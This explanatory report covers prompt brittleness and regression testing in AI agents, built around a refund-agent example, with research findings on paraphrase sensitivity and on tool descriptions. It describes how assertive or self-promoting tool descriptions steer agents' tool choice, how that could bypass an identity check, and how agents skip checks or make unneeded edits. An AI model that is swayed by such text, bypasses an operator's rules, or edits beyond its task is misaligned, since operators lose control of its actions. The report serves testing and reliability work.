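# Prompt brittleness in AI agents and the difficulty of testing for behavioural regressions

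## What is an agent scaffold, and what counts as a behavioural regression?

An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop so that the model can look things up, change records and work through a task in many steps. This software, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and determines when a run continues or stops. The person or company that configures and deploys an agent is its operator, and the people who bring it tasks are its users.

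Operators steer agents mostly through standing instructions and short descriptions of each tool, which they revise as complaints come in. Model providers also release new versions of the underlying models. Any of these changes can affect an agent's behaviour in ways its operator did not intend. Prompt brittleness is a change in behaviour that is disproportionate or unrelated to the meaning of an edit. A behavioural regression is the loss, after a change, of behaviour that the operator wanted and the agent previously showed.

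An online shop might deploy an agent to handle refunds, instruct it to verify a customer's identity before issuing any refund, and give it two tools, verify_identity and process_refund. This arrangement is ordinary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, uses a refund task with tools of the same names. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, requires the agent to authenticate every retail customer, even one who has already supplied a user ID. Customer service also exposes the failures that operators care about. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misread customer intent.

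### The agent loop

A refund request passes through the loop like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a request to the model. It puts together the system prompt (the standing instructions, including the identity rule), the definitions of the two tools, and the customer's message asking for money back on a broken kettle.
2. The model answers either with text or with a tool call, which is a structured output naming a tool and its arguments. A sensible first answer here is text that asks for the customer's email address, and the scaffold then waits for a reply.
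3. When the reply arrives, the scaffold sends the whole conversation again with the reply added. The model now calls verify_identity, and the scaffold runs that tool against the shop's database.
4. The scaffold appends the call and its result to the conversation and queries the model once more.
5. The loop repeats, through a call to process_refund, until the model returns text with no tool call in it.

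*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a minimal coding agent for research, with a complete loop of 18 lines of code and a system prompt of 33 lines. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold has to rebuild and resend the context every time. An edited sentence in the system prompt therefore reaches the model at every step of a run, both before and after the identity check and again before the payment. In long runs, the conversation can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, and the model continues from that.

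Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request and the operator's code carries it out. The model receives the tool's schema and the returned result, but never the code. Its only information about process_refund is therefore the text the operator wrote about it and the results of any earlier calls.

The full record of a run is called its trajectory. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines it as the sequence of the initial context, the model's first response, the environment's reply, the model's next response, and so on to the last tool result. The environment's replies belong in the record because they influence the model's later output, just as its own earlier text does.

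### What the operator can edit, and what lies out of reach

The shop can edit the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the code inside the tools and the scaffold's own rules, such as how many steps a run may take. It can also choose the model version and adjust some settings that providers offer, such as an effort level that controls how much work the model puts into a response. The instruction stack is all the instruction text and tool definitions that a scaffold adds to the user's request. The term comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026), which describes one captured request from the coding agent Claude Code in which the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the whole. Operators write nearly all of the stack if they build a scaffold from scratch, but inherit most of it if they adopt a vendor's scaffold.

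Some of the model's input comes from the provider. Bolin explains that, for Codex, OpenAI's server supplies the content of the system message and fixes the order in which the system message, tools and instructions reach the model. Anthropic's interface adds its own system prompt whenever a request includes tools. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists this prompt as 286 tokens (word fragments) long for Claude Opus 5.5 and 675 for the older Claude Opus 4.7. An operator who changes only the model's name may therefore also change text they didn't write.

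The operator cannot read the raw reasoning behind an action either. Recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns it in raw form. The operator can get a summary written by a different model, though on the newest Claude models they have to request it. If the refund agent skips an identity check, the shop can see in the trajectory that the call is missing, but it can read at most a summary of the agent's reasoning.

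Developers may have just as little control over randomness. A language model generates text by sampling each token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely it samples. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that temperature must be 1.0 or unset for that model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the sampling settings. On these models, a request that tries to force a tool call returns an error, so the shop has no setting that would make verify_identity come first.

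A developer could instead enforce the rule in code by having process_refund return an error unless verify_identity has already succeeded. Yao and colleagues built their simulated businesses partly this way. A payment method missing from the customer's profile triggers an error, whereas the airline's baggage allowances exist only as policy text that the agent must apply. A rule in code applies regardless of how the prompt is worded. But many rules are hard to write as code, such as the same airline's instruction to offer compensation only to customers who complain and explicitly ask for it. Those rules are written in prose, so whether the agent follows them depends on how the model responds to the text.

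### Regression, intent and brittleness

An agent has regressed only if it stops doing something that it used to do reliably and that its operator still wants. A refund agent that has never reliably checked identities has a defect, but it has not regressed. If the shop deliberately deletes the identity rule and the checks stop, that is not a regression either. According to Anthropic, regression tests check whether the agent still handles all the tasks it used to, and their pass rate should be close to 100%.

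Intent-following means doing what the operator meant, which often includes constraints that a task's success score leaves out. Yao and colleagues score a run by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and checking that the agent's messages contain the necessary facts. They acknowledge that a run can pass both checks and still break policy, for example when the agent issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. A refund of the right amount to the right card would also pass if the agent skipped the identity check, because that check doesn't change the orders database. To close this gap, the refund task in Anthropic's guide adds a grader (the code, model or person that decides whether a run passed) that requires a call to verify_identity.

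Suppose the shop edits its system prompt on Monday, and on Tuesday an employee finds a refund that went out with no identity check. The edit may not have caused this, even though the timing suggests it did.

The skipped check on Tuesday may be ordinary variation between runs. If the agent skipped the check in 2% of runs before the edit, an occasional skip afterwards is to be expected. Runs can vary even when the operator sets the temperature to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B ten times through the same 500 software-repair tasks at temperature zero, with the same scaffold, and its score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute such differences to floating-point precision, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests. One bad run therefore cannot establish a regression, so the operator has to compare the rate of skipped checks before and after the edit.

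The change in behaviour may also be what the edit was meant to produce. If Monday's new line was "treat customers who are logged in as verified", fewer calls to verify_identity are what the shop asked for. Similarly, when Valente noticed that his coding agent sometimes modified files it had never read, he added a line requiring it to read each file first. A fall in such edits would be the intended effect.

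Brittleness is the change in behaviour left after random variation and an edit's intended effect are accounted for, and it takes two forms. The first occurs when an edit keeps the meaning of the prompt. Suppose the shop changes "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund" to "before you issue a refund, verify who the customer is", and the share of refunds with a check falls. Since both sentences ask for the same thing, the expected change is zero and any shift beyond chance counts as brittleness. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li et al., 2025) cites several studies in which a slight change in phrasing or order produced considerable drift in the same version of a model.

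The other form is a side effect of an edit that does change the meaning. Suppose the shop adds "keep replies under three sentences". Replies get shorter, as intended, but the agent also stops asking for the email address it needs for the identity check. Side effects are harder to establish than reactions to a rewording, because somebody has to say which behaviours the edit should have changed. With "resolve each request in as few steps as possible", the answer is unclear. An identity check is a step, so an agent that drops it has arguably followed one of the operator's two conflicting instructions. An operator who writes down beforehand what an edit should and should not change at least has something to test against.

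Brittleness and regression overlap, but either can occur without the other. If rewording a prompt happens to make the agent more careful, the agent is brittle but has not regressed. A fault in the verify_identity tool can cause a regression even when no prompt has been edited.

### Why ordinary regression tests do not carry over

Regression testing is an old practice in software engineering. A developer writes tests that run the program on fixed inputs and check the outputs, then reruns them after each change to the code. The method relies on the same input giving the same output. When that holds, a test that passed yesterday and fails today points to a change in between.

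An agent breaks this assumption, and it also makes it harder to define a correct output. Hasan and colleagues illustrate both problems with an invented home assistant. A user says that it is too dark to read, and the agent turns on the lights. Some weeks later, the provider updates the model without announcing it. Given the same sentence, the agent now sometimes turns on the lights and sometimes politely asks whether to turn on the reading lamp. Either response is plausible in conversation, but they are different actions, and users notice that the assistant needs more prodding. A test that requires one exact string fails on harmless rewordings, while a looser test that accepts any helpful reply misses the change in behaviour.

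A test has to measure how often an agent produces acceptable outputs, not just check a single output. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises teams to run evaluations in batches and track the aggregate pass rate over time, rather than block a code change because of one noisy run.

### Measuring success over repeated runs

Three measures of that rate are common in the literature. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it suits work such as code generation, where a reliable check can identify a successful attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for settings such as customer service, where each attempt handles a real person's request.

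To estimate them, an operator runs each task n times and counts the number of passes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a (zero if b is larger than a), the estimators are:

pass@1 = average over tasks of c / n

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The last formula gives the fraction of possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run passed. The n recorded runs can form C(n, k) different groups of k, and C(c, k) of those contain only passes.

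If the refund agent completes a task correctly in 8 of 10 runs, its pass@1 on that task is 0.80. The 10 runs contain C(10, 5) = 252 different groups of five runs, of which C(8, 5) = 56 contain only passes, so the estimated pass^5 is 56/252, or about 0.22. The estimated pass@5 is 1 because only two runs failed, so every group of five includes a success.

Raising 0.80 to the fifth power would give 0.33 instead. That would be correct if 0.80 were the agent's true success rate, but it is an estimate from ten runs, and raising a noisy estimate to a power gives a result that is too high on average. The counting formula is right on average, but any single result is imprecise. Nine passes out of ten would have given 0.50, and seven would have given 0.08.

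The shortcut also misleads across a suite of several tasks, because agents with the same average pass@1 can differ considerably in consistency. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task passes three attempts in a row about 42% of the time. An agent that always completes one task and completes a second half the time also has an average pass@1 of 0.75, but its pass^3 is the average of 1 and 0.125, or about 0.56.

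In practice the measures differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt with one scaffold. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. In 2024 experiments by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

For the refund agent, pass^k is the natural choice, provided that the grader fails any run with an unverified refund. A shop processes so many refunds that even a low failure rate matters. If 1% of a thousand daily refunds skip the check, ten go out unverified every day, even though pass@1 is 0.99.

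## How much does the wording of an instruction change what an agent does?

Researchers measured brittleness in question-answering models before agents were in common use. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only the formatting of their prompts, such as the separators, spacing and capital letters around a question and its worked examples. The accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models were also sensitive, as were models given more worked examples or extra training in following instructions.

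Two years later, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Many benchmarks score an answer by searching for an exact string or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options. If a new template leads a model to write "the second option" where the grader expects "B", the grader marks a correct answer wrong. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, scores varied far less between templates and model rankings were more consistent.

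This objection is weaker for agents, because a test can observe their actions directly. For example, it can check whether the refund agent called verify_identity before it paid, regardless of how the agent phrased its reply. But the objection still applies wherever a score depends on text that the agent writes, such as a final answer that has to match a key.

### Rewording the user's request

The most detailed measurements on agents come from researchers at Princeton University. The final version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which they published at the ICML conference in 2026, covers 15 models, one more than the preprint:

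- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The researchers gave the agents 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine several pieces of information. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because they contain errors. Each agent attempted every task five times with the original wording. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos, lowercase letters and sentence fragments. In the airline tasks, the simulated customer kept up that style for the rest of the conversation.

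The paraphrases replaced the user's words, not the operator's, so the results show how well an agent handles differently phrased requests. They are only indirect evidence about the effects of editing a system prompt.

The researchers scored each agent with a capped ratio:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

Acc_0 is the agent's accuracy with the original wording, and Acc_para is its accuracy with the paraphrases. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard of the results, lists overall prompt scores from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87. So the typical agent lost about an eighth of its successes when users phrased the same requests more casually.

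Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that model's results on the airline tasks, and matching pages cover GPT-5.2, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 (xhigh) and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The fault score in the table is the same capped ratio, calculated with failing tools instead of paraphrases.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Prompt score | Fault score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
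| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh), earlier release | 67.7% | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, earlier release | 42.3% | 0.737 | 0.806 |

The last two rows come from a release of the dashboard that covered 13 agents, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

Multiplying GPT-5.2's accuracy by its prompt score gives an accuracy of about 52.6% with paraphrases, a fall of nearly eight percentage points. On 26 tasks, that is equivalent to failing two more, so a few awkward paraphrases could account for the whole gap.

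### What the capped ratio hides

Because the score is capped at 1, it hides any improvement. If an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks with the original wording and 30% with paraphrases, the ratio is 1.5 but the published score is 1, the same as for an agent whose results did not change. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score could mean that its success rate rose or stayed the same, and with an accuracy of 20.5% it had few successes to lose. An operator would want to know about changes in both directions, since an agent that does better when customers write carelessly is still sensitive to wording.

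Averaging also hides changes, even without the cap. Suppose an agent fails ten tasks it used to pass and passes ten it used to fail. Its accuracy is unchanged and its score is 1, although its result changed on twenty tasks.

The cap also lowers scores when results are noisy. The measured ratio for an agent unaffected by wording varies around 1 by chance, and the cap reduces ratios above 1 to exactly 1 while leaving those below 1 unchanged. If the variation is normal with standard deviation s, the expected score is 1 − s/√(2π), or roughly 1 − 0.4s. With s at 0.10, the agent would average 0.96.

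However, noise probably does not explain most of the loss. The fault scores use the same formula and tasks but average 0.97 across the 15 agents, compared with 0.86 for the prompt scores.

### Why agents tolerate broken tools better than casual phrasing

In the fault test, the researchers made tool calls fail at random with timeouts, server errors and similar problems. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, whereas only two did so when given paraphrased instructions. The researchers call this counterintuitive, since one would expect a technical failure to do more damage than a typo.

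Part of the explanation may be that the fault test is much milder. Paraphrasing alters the request in every run, but the fault test interferes with only one call in five. According to an appendix to the preprint, the code that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) return an error to the agent. At that rate, the agent would see no fault in more than three-quarters of runs with a dozen tool calls.

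An error message shows an agent that something has gone wrong, and trying again is usually the right response. But an agent that misreads a casually worded request may get no such signal.

When the instructions were paraphrased, most of the leading models in the preprint lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* includes an agent that kept only 70% of its accuracy with paraphrases and lost none with tool faults. The researchers' explanation is that a rephrased airline request still leads to the same few valid tool calls, while a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

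Scoring could also contribute to the difference. The airline grader checks the final state of a database, but GAIA's grader compares a written answer with a key and allows only some variation in format. An agent could lose points if a paraphrase makes the requested format less clear, even if its research was just as good.

The paraphrases also don't always keep the meaning. One question in the preprint asks for the population, in the most recent census, of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them, and asks only for "recent census data". The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only checks they describe remove stray formatting and very short outputs. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from agents responding reasonably to a different question.

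The final version's GAIA results are more trustworthy than the preprint's. The researchers found that agents could get the benchmark's answers from a file they could access and from websites that host copies of the questions, so they blocked access to both. These leaks could have distorted the paraphrase test, because an agent that finds a copy by searching for a question's exact words may miss it once the question is reworded.

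### Changing the operator's instructions

Operators mostly edit their own instructions rather than their users' requests. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide $10 between themselves and another participant, and varied the system prompt. Switching between short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. A long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models much more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout.

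The experiment tested single decisions without tools, and each model classified its own answers, so some of the differences may come from the classification. Still, the experiment illustrates how a long block of general instructions can influence a decision that an operator might not expect it to affect.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, but applied the correct fix before the agents started. The agents should have left the program alone, apart from any edits to tests or documentation. Given only the bug report, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and scaffold.

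The researchers then tried three other instructions on two of the models. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or abstain if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

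Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained correctly in 80.5% of cases under the last instruction and 65.5% under the one above it. Only the last instruction explicitly permits the agent to do nothing, so brittleness does not explain the whole gap.

When told to "reproduce the issue, then address it", GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained less often than when it was given only the bug report. The drop was 13 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.000065). This response is harder to defend, because an agent that tries to reproduce a bug should be more likely to discover that the bug is gone. One possible reason for the drop is that "then address it" presupposes a problem to address.

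A test of ordinary bug fixing would have missed these shifts. When the bugs were still present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed between 70.0% and 72.5% of them under all four instructions. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 60.8% with the bare report and 69.0% when the instruction told it to edit the code. An operator who watched only that score might have kept the new instruction as an improvement, even though the share of outdated reports the agent handled correctly would have fallen from 60.5% to 36.5%.

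Permission to abstain can also lead agents to make no change when the code needs work. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with 150 cases in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no change in 70.7% of these cases with the bare report and in 81.3% with permission to abstain. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. The added option thus improved one behaviour that the operator wanted and worsened another. Anthropic encountered the same pattern with a length limit in Claude Code's instructions.

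Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest of four settings to the highest did not make up for the wording. Its rate of correct abstention rose only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that agents need to be told that doing nothing can count as success.

### Open-ended instructions and small samples

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, with prompts that left almost everything to the agent, like "Do what you want." To test how much the results depended on the exact wording, they reworded two of the prompts in two ways each. They ran the new versions on two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ten times for each combination of model, wording and setting.

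Some behaviours shifted dramatically:

- An initial pilot of 80 runs used a nearly empty folder. One model had been testing its restrictions in about three turns per run, mostly by reasoning about code libraries that it could not import. With the reworded prompts, it almost stopped doing so.
- A second pilot of 80 runs used the city records. The share of Llama's runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task rose from 53% with "Do what you want." to 80% with one rewording and 100% with the other.
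- In a later extension with a college's course records, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt. The figure was 0% with one rewording and 100% with another.

With only ten runs per cell, eight successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94% (95% confidence interval). Kozachek and Srivastava also repeated the original prompt, unchanged, on the city records with the same 15 random seeds. Llama produced something in 100% of runs, up from 53%, as large a jump as any that followed a rewording. The rise in the second pilot is therefore no evidence that the wording mattered.

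Sampling error in ten runs can't explain a swing as large as Qwen's, from 0% to 100%. But the researchers detected these statements by searching the model's written thoughts for fixed patterns, so the new prompt may have changed Qwen's wording rather than its willingness to act. Hua and colleagues described this kind of scoring problem.

The type of output varied less across wordings than how often the agents produced it. Llama's files contained only boilerplate under every rewording. Qwen wrote few files, but they generally agreed with the records. Testing a new wording on a handful of runs may show an operator what sort of work an agent does, but not how often it does it.

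### Newer models and literal instruction-following

Newer models seem less sensitive to how users phrase requests, but the improvement is uneven, and the Princeton researchers describe the gains among the latest leading models as generally modest. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy when the airline tasks were reworded, while GPT-5.2 completed about 13% fewer of them. Comparing these results with the 76-point spread from 2023 would overstate the progress, because that spread is the largest gap between formats for one model, whereas the Princeton scores average over paraphrases.

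An operator cannot infer from an agent's general ability how well it will handle rewording. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and prompt score is only about 0.12. The four most accurate agents have prompt scores between 0.84 and 0.90, while the two highest prompt scores, 0.96 and 0.95, belong to agents with accuracies of 50% and 71%.

Progress is less evident when a new wording changes the emphasis or implications of an instruction. The rate of correct abstention for GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, ranged from 36.5% to 88.5% across four short instructions.

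In principle, an agent can follow instructions closely without being sensitive to their wording. An ideal agent would change its behaviour when the meaning of an instruction changes, but not when only the wording does. GPT-5.5 came close on the airline tasks. Its accuracy was high, paraphrases caused no measured loss, and about 94% of its runs had no rule violations.

An agent can be insensitive to wording and still perform badly. Claude 3 Haiku had the same perfect prompt score as GPT-5.5, but it broke at least one of the rules the researchers checked, such as verifying identity or charging the correct amount, in about 64% of runs. Its success rate did not fall when customers changed their phrasing, but it often failed to do what the operator wanted, however customers phrased their requests.

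In practice, though, the two qualities can conflict, because two versions of an instruction rarely have exactly the same implications. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstentions varied by 52 percentage points between instructions, compared with 24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It did better than Claude when the instruction permitted abstaining and worse when the instruction told it to edit. This is consistent with GPT-5.4 mini following instructions more literally, although two models are too few to establish a general rule.

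Unintended implications in an operator's instructions can do more harm when the agent is more literal. Suppose the shop changes "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund" to "verify the customer's identity, then issue the refund". The steps and their order are the same, and the person making the edit may see it as a change of style. But the new wording implies that the check will succeed, and an agent that takes it literally might refund a customer who has just failed verification.

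## How do tool descriptions change which actions an agent takes?

The model never sees a tool's code, so it chooses between tools by reading their definitions. Each definition consists of a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a comparison in which the model picks the tool whose text seems to fit the request best. The model may therefore call nothing if no description seems to fit, even though the right tool is available, and it calls the wrong tool if that tool's description seems to fit better.

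A tool's description also influences how the model fills in the arguments. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, give the example of a tool that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance. Its description says callers can use "start and end" instead of a preset period, but doesn't list these as arguments or give a date format. A model asked about a single month may fall back on a preset period and download several years of prices. The answer could still be correct, so a test of the final answer would pass despite the higher cost.

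### Tools from outside parties

Operators increasingly use tools that somebody else wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard proposed by Anthropic, connects agents to such tools. The tools' supplier runs or publishes a server. A client in the operator's scaffold connects to it, requests a list of its tools, and puts their names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the client passes the call to the server and returns the result. The refund shop could connect to a payment company's MCP server instead of writing process_refund itself.

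The text then belongs to the payment company. If the company rewords a description on a server it hosts, the shop's agent reads the new wording the next time the client fetches the tool list, even though nobody at the shop has edited anything. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 servers, notes that a server can change its list of tools at any time, though only 226 of the servers declared that they might.

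*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) catalogues tool changes from the version histories of 515 servers. Some updates only reword a description, while others add, replace or remove tools. One recurring pattern is to add a tool and rewrite the descriptions of the existing ones.

An operator may have trouble detecting a change to a tool description. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the MCP registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so its records don't show when a description has been reworded. The registry does version other fields, and in those, 40.6% of the servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier.

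An operator could save a copy of each description and compare it with the current one, but this catches only changes in the text. The same call can also produce different results in different versions of a tool. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a call that modified data in one version of DBHub, a database tool, even though the tool was in read-only mode. A later version rejected the same call, although the schema had not changed. In another case, a request to GitHub's server to create a repository, specifying only a name, produced a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4.

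### Two tools that do the same job

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, measured how far wording alone can shift a model's choice of tool. They started with the simplest tests in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which each pair one request with one suitable tool. To each test they added a second tool with an identical interface but an edited description. They ran every test with the edited tool listed first and again with it listed second, so that a preference for one position would not distort the comparison.

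The paper measures the correct usage rate, which is the share of tests in which the model calls a given tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. A model can call both tools in the same test, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

Some edits made the description more assertive about when to use the tool. Others added figures, a usage example, mentions of well-known companies or a claim that the tool was actively maintained. The rest changed the description's length, tone or language. With the right edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool more than ten times as much as its unedited competitor. Assertive wording alone made GPT-4.1 choose a tool up to seven times as often, and combining several edits had the strongest effect overall.

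Faghih and colleagues then tested the most effective edits against each other on 17 models of different sizes and types. Assertive wording and the combined edit did best overall. Claiming that a tool was actively maintained worked particularly well on proprietary models. Larger models and those trained to reason before answering were also susceptible.

Some of these preferences are defensible, since a person choosing between two otherwise identical tools might also prefer the one described as actively maintained. But the model can't check that claim, and nothing ensures that the description matches what the tool does. Because the two tools had the same interface and purpose, the experiment also can't show that the edits made agents less successful.

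For an operator, though, two tools that do the same job may not be interchangeable. Suppose the shop enforces its identity rule in the code of process_refund. The payment company then adds another tool, create_refund, with a more assertive description. If the agent switches to create_refund, customers still get their money, but the refunds bypass the identity rule.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models, and there seems to be no direct replication on the leading models of 2026. The closest follow-up is *BiasBusters* (2025), which gave seven models a choice between functionally equivalent tools from different providers. The models either kept choosing one provider or favoured tools that came earlier in the context. Reordering a list of tools could therefore change which one an agent uses.

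Wang and colleagues also tested competing servers, using ten groups of five real ones. The servers in each group had equivalent functions, such as file access or calendar management, and the researchers rewrote the descriptions of one server per group. GPT-4o mini, another old model, chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests. The researchers compare this with a baseline of 20%, the share expected if the model chose at random, but they didn't measure how often it chose the same server before the rewrite. Given the fixations that *BiasBusters* found, that share could have been well above or below 20%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

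### Better descriptions and task success

Hasan and colleagues examined whether better tool descriptions help agents complete tasks. They first graded the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, 23 of them run by official organisations such as GitHub and PayPal. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points: its purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, explanation of parameters, examples, and overall length and completeness. An average below 3 on any point counted as a defect.

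By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. About 90% failed to give the tool's limitations or explain when to use it, and 56% did not make the tool's purpose clear. PayPal's entire description of one tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers did no better than those maintained by volunteers. The standard is demanding, however, and 44% of the descriptions would pass if a clear purpose were enough.

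The researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini expand the descriptions, supplying it with records of real tool calls so that it would not have to invent examples and limitations. They tested the results on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains, with four models from 2025. Each model's overall success rate rose:

| Model | Success, original | Success, expanded | Steps, original | Steps, expanded |
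|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain across the four models was 5.85 percentage points. Among the 24 combinations of model and domain, success rose in 13, stayed the same in six and fell in four, which is the 16.67% that the researchers report as regressions. One combination failed to run. The median change among the other 23 was only 2.57 points, because much of the overall improvement came from large gains in a few domains, especially finance.

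The four regressions are weaker evidence of harm than the percentage suggests. Judging by the success rates, three of them each come from one extra failed task, which random variation could easily produce. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 fell from 15 successes to 10 on the 55 web-search tasks. But the researchers had to use a different search server for that domain from the one used for the original results, so the new descriptions may not have caused the drop.

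A broader weakness of the comparison is that Hasan and colleagues ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next-80B. For the other three models, they took the original success rates from an earlier publication. Qwen3-Next-80B solved 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.02), and did not get worse in any domain. To save space, it received only the purpose, guidelines and limitations of each tool.

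### The cost of longer descriptions

The median increase in steps was 67.46%. Agents with fuller descriptions explored more, which often brought them closer to a solution without completing it. In one navigation task, Qwen3-Next-80B took 19 steps instead of nine and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of eight, which still counted as a failure. The paper reports that this model took fewer steps on average with the fuller descriptions, but more steps on about three-quarters of its tasks. These two results are hard to reconcile.

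Extra steps can make a run fail as well as cost more. The benchmark stops a run after a set number of steps, and many runs that had passed at least 80% of their checks failed overall because they reached this limit. If an operator improves a description without raising the scaffold's step limit, tasks that the agent used to complete could go unfinished. The scaffold also resends the added text at every step, which raises costs further, and tool definitions already take up a large share of a coding agent's requests.

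### Which parts of a description matter

To find out which parts of the description were responsible, Hasan and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to measure their effect. They chose five combinations of model and domain, three in which the full description had helped and two in which it had not. The table gives the success rates.

| Content of the descriptions | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
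|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| All parts | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
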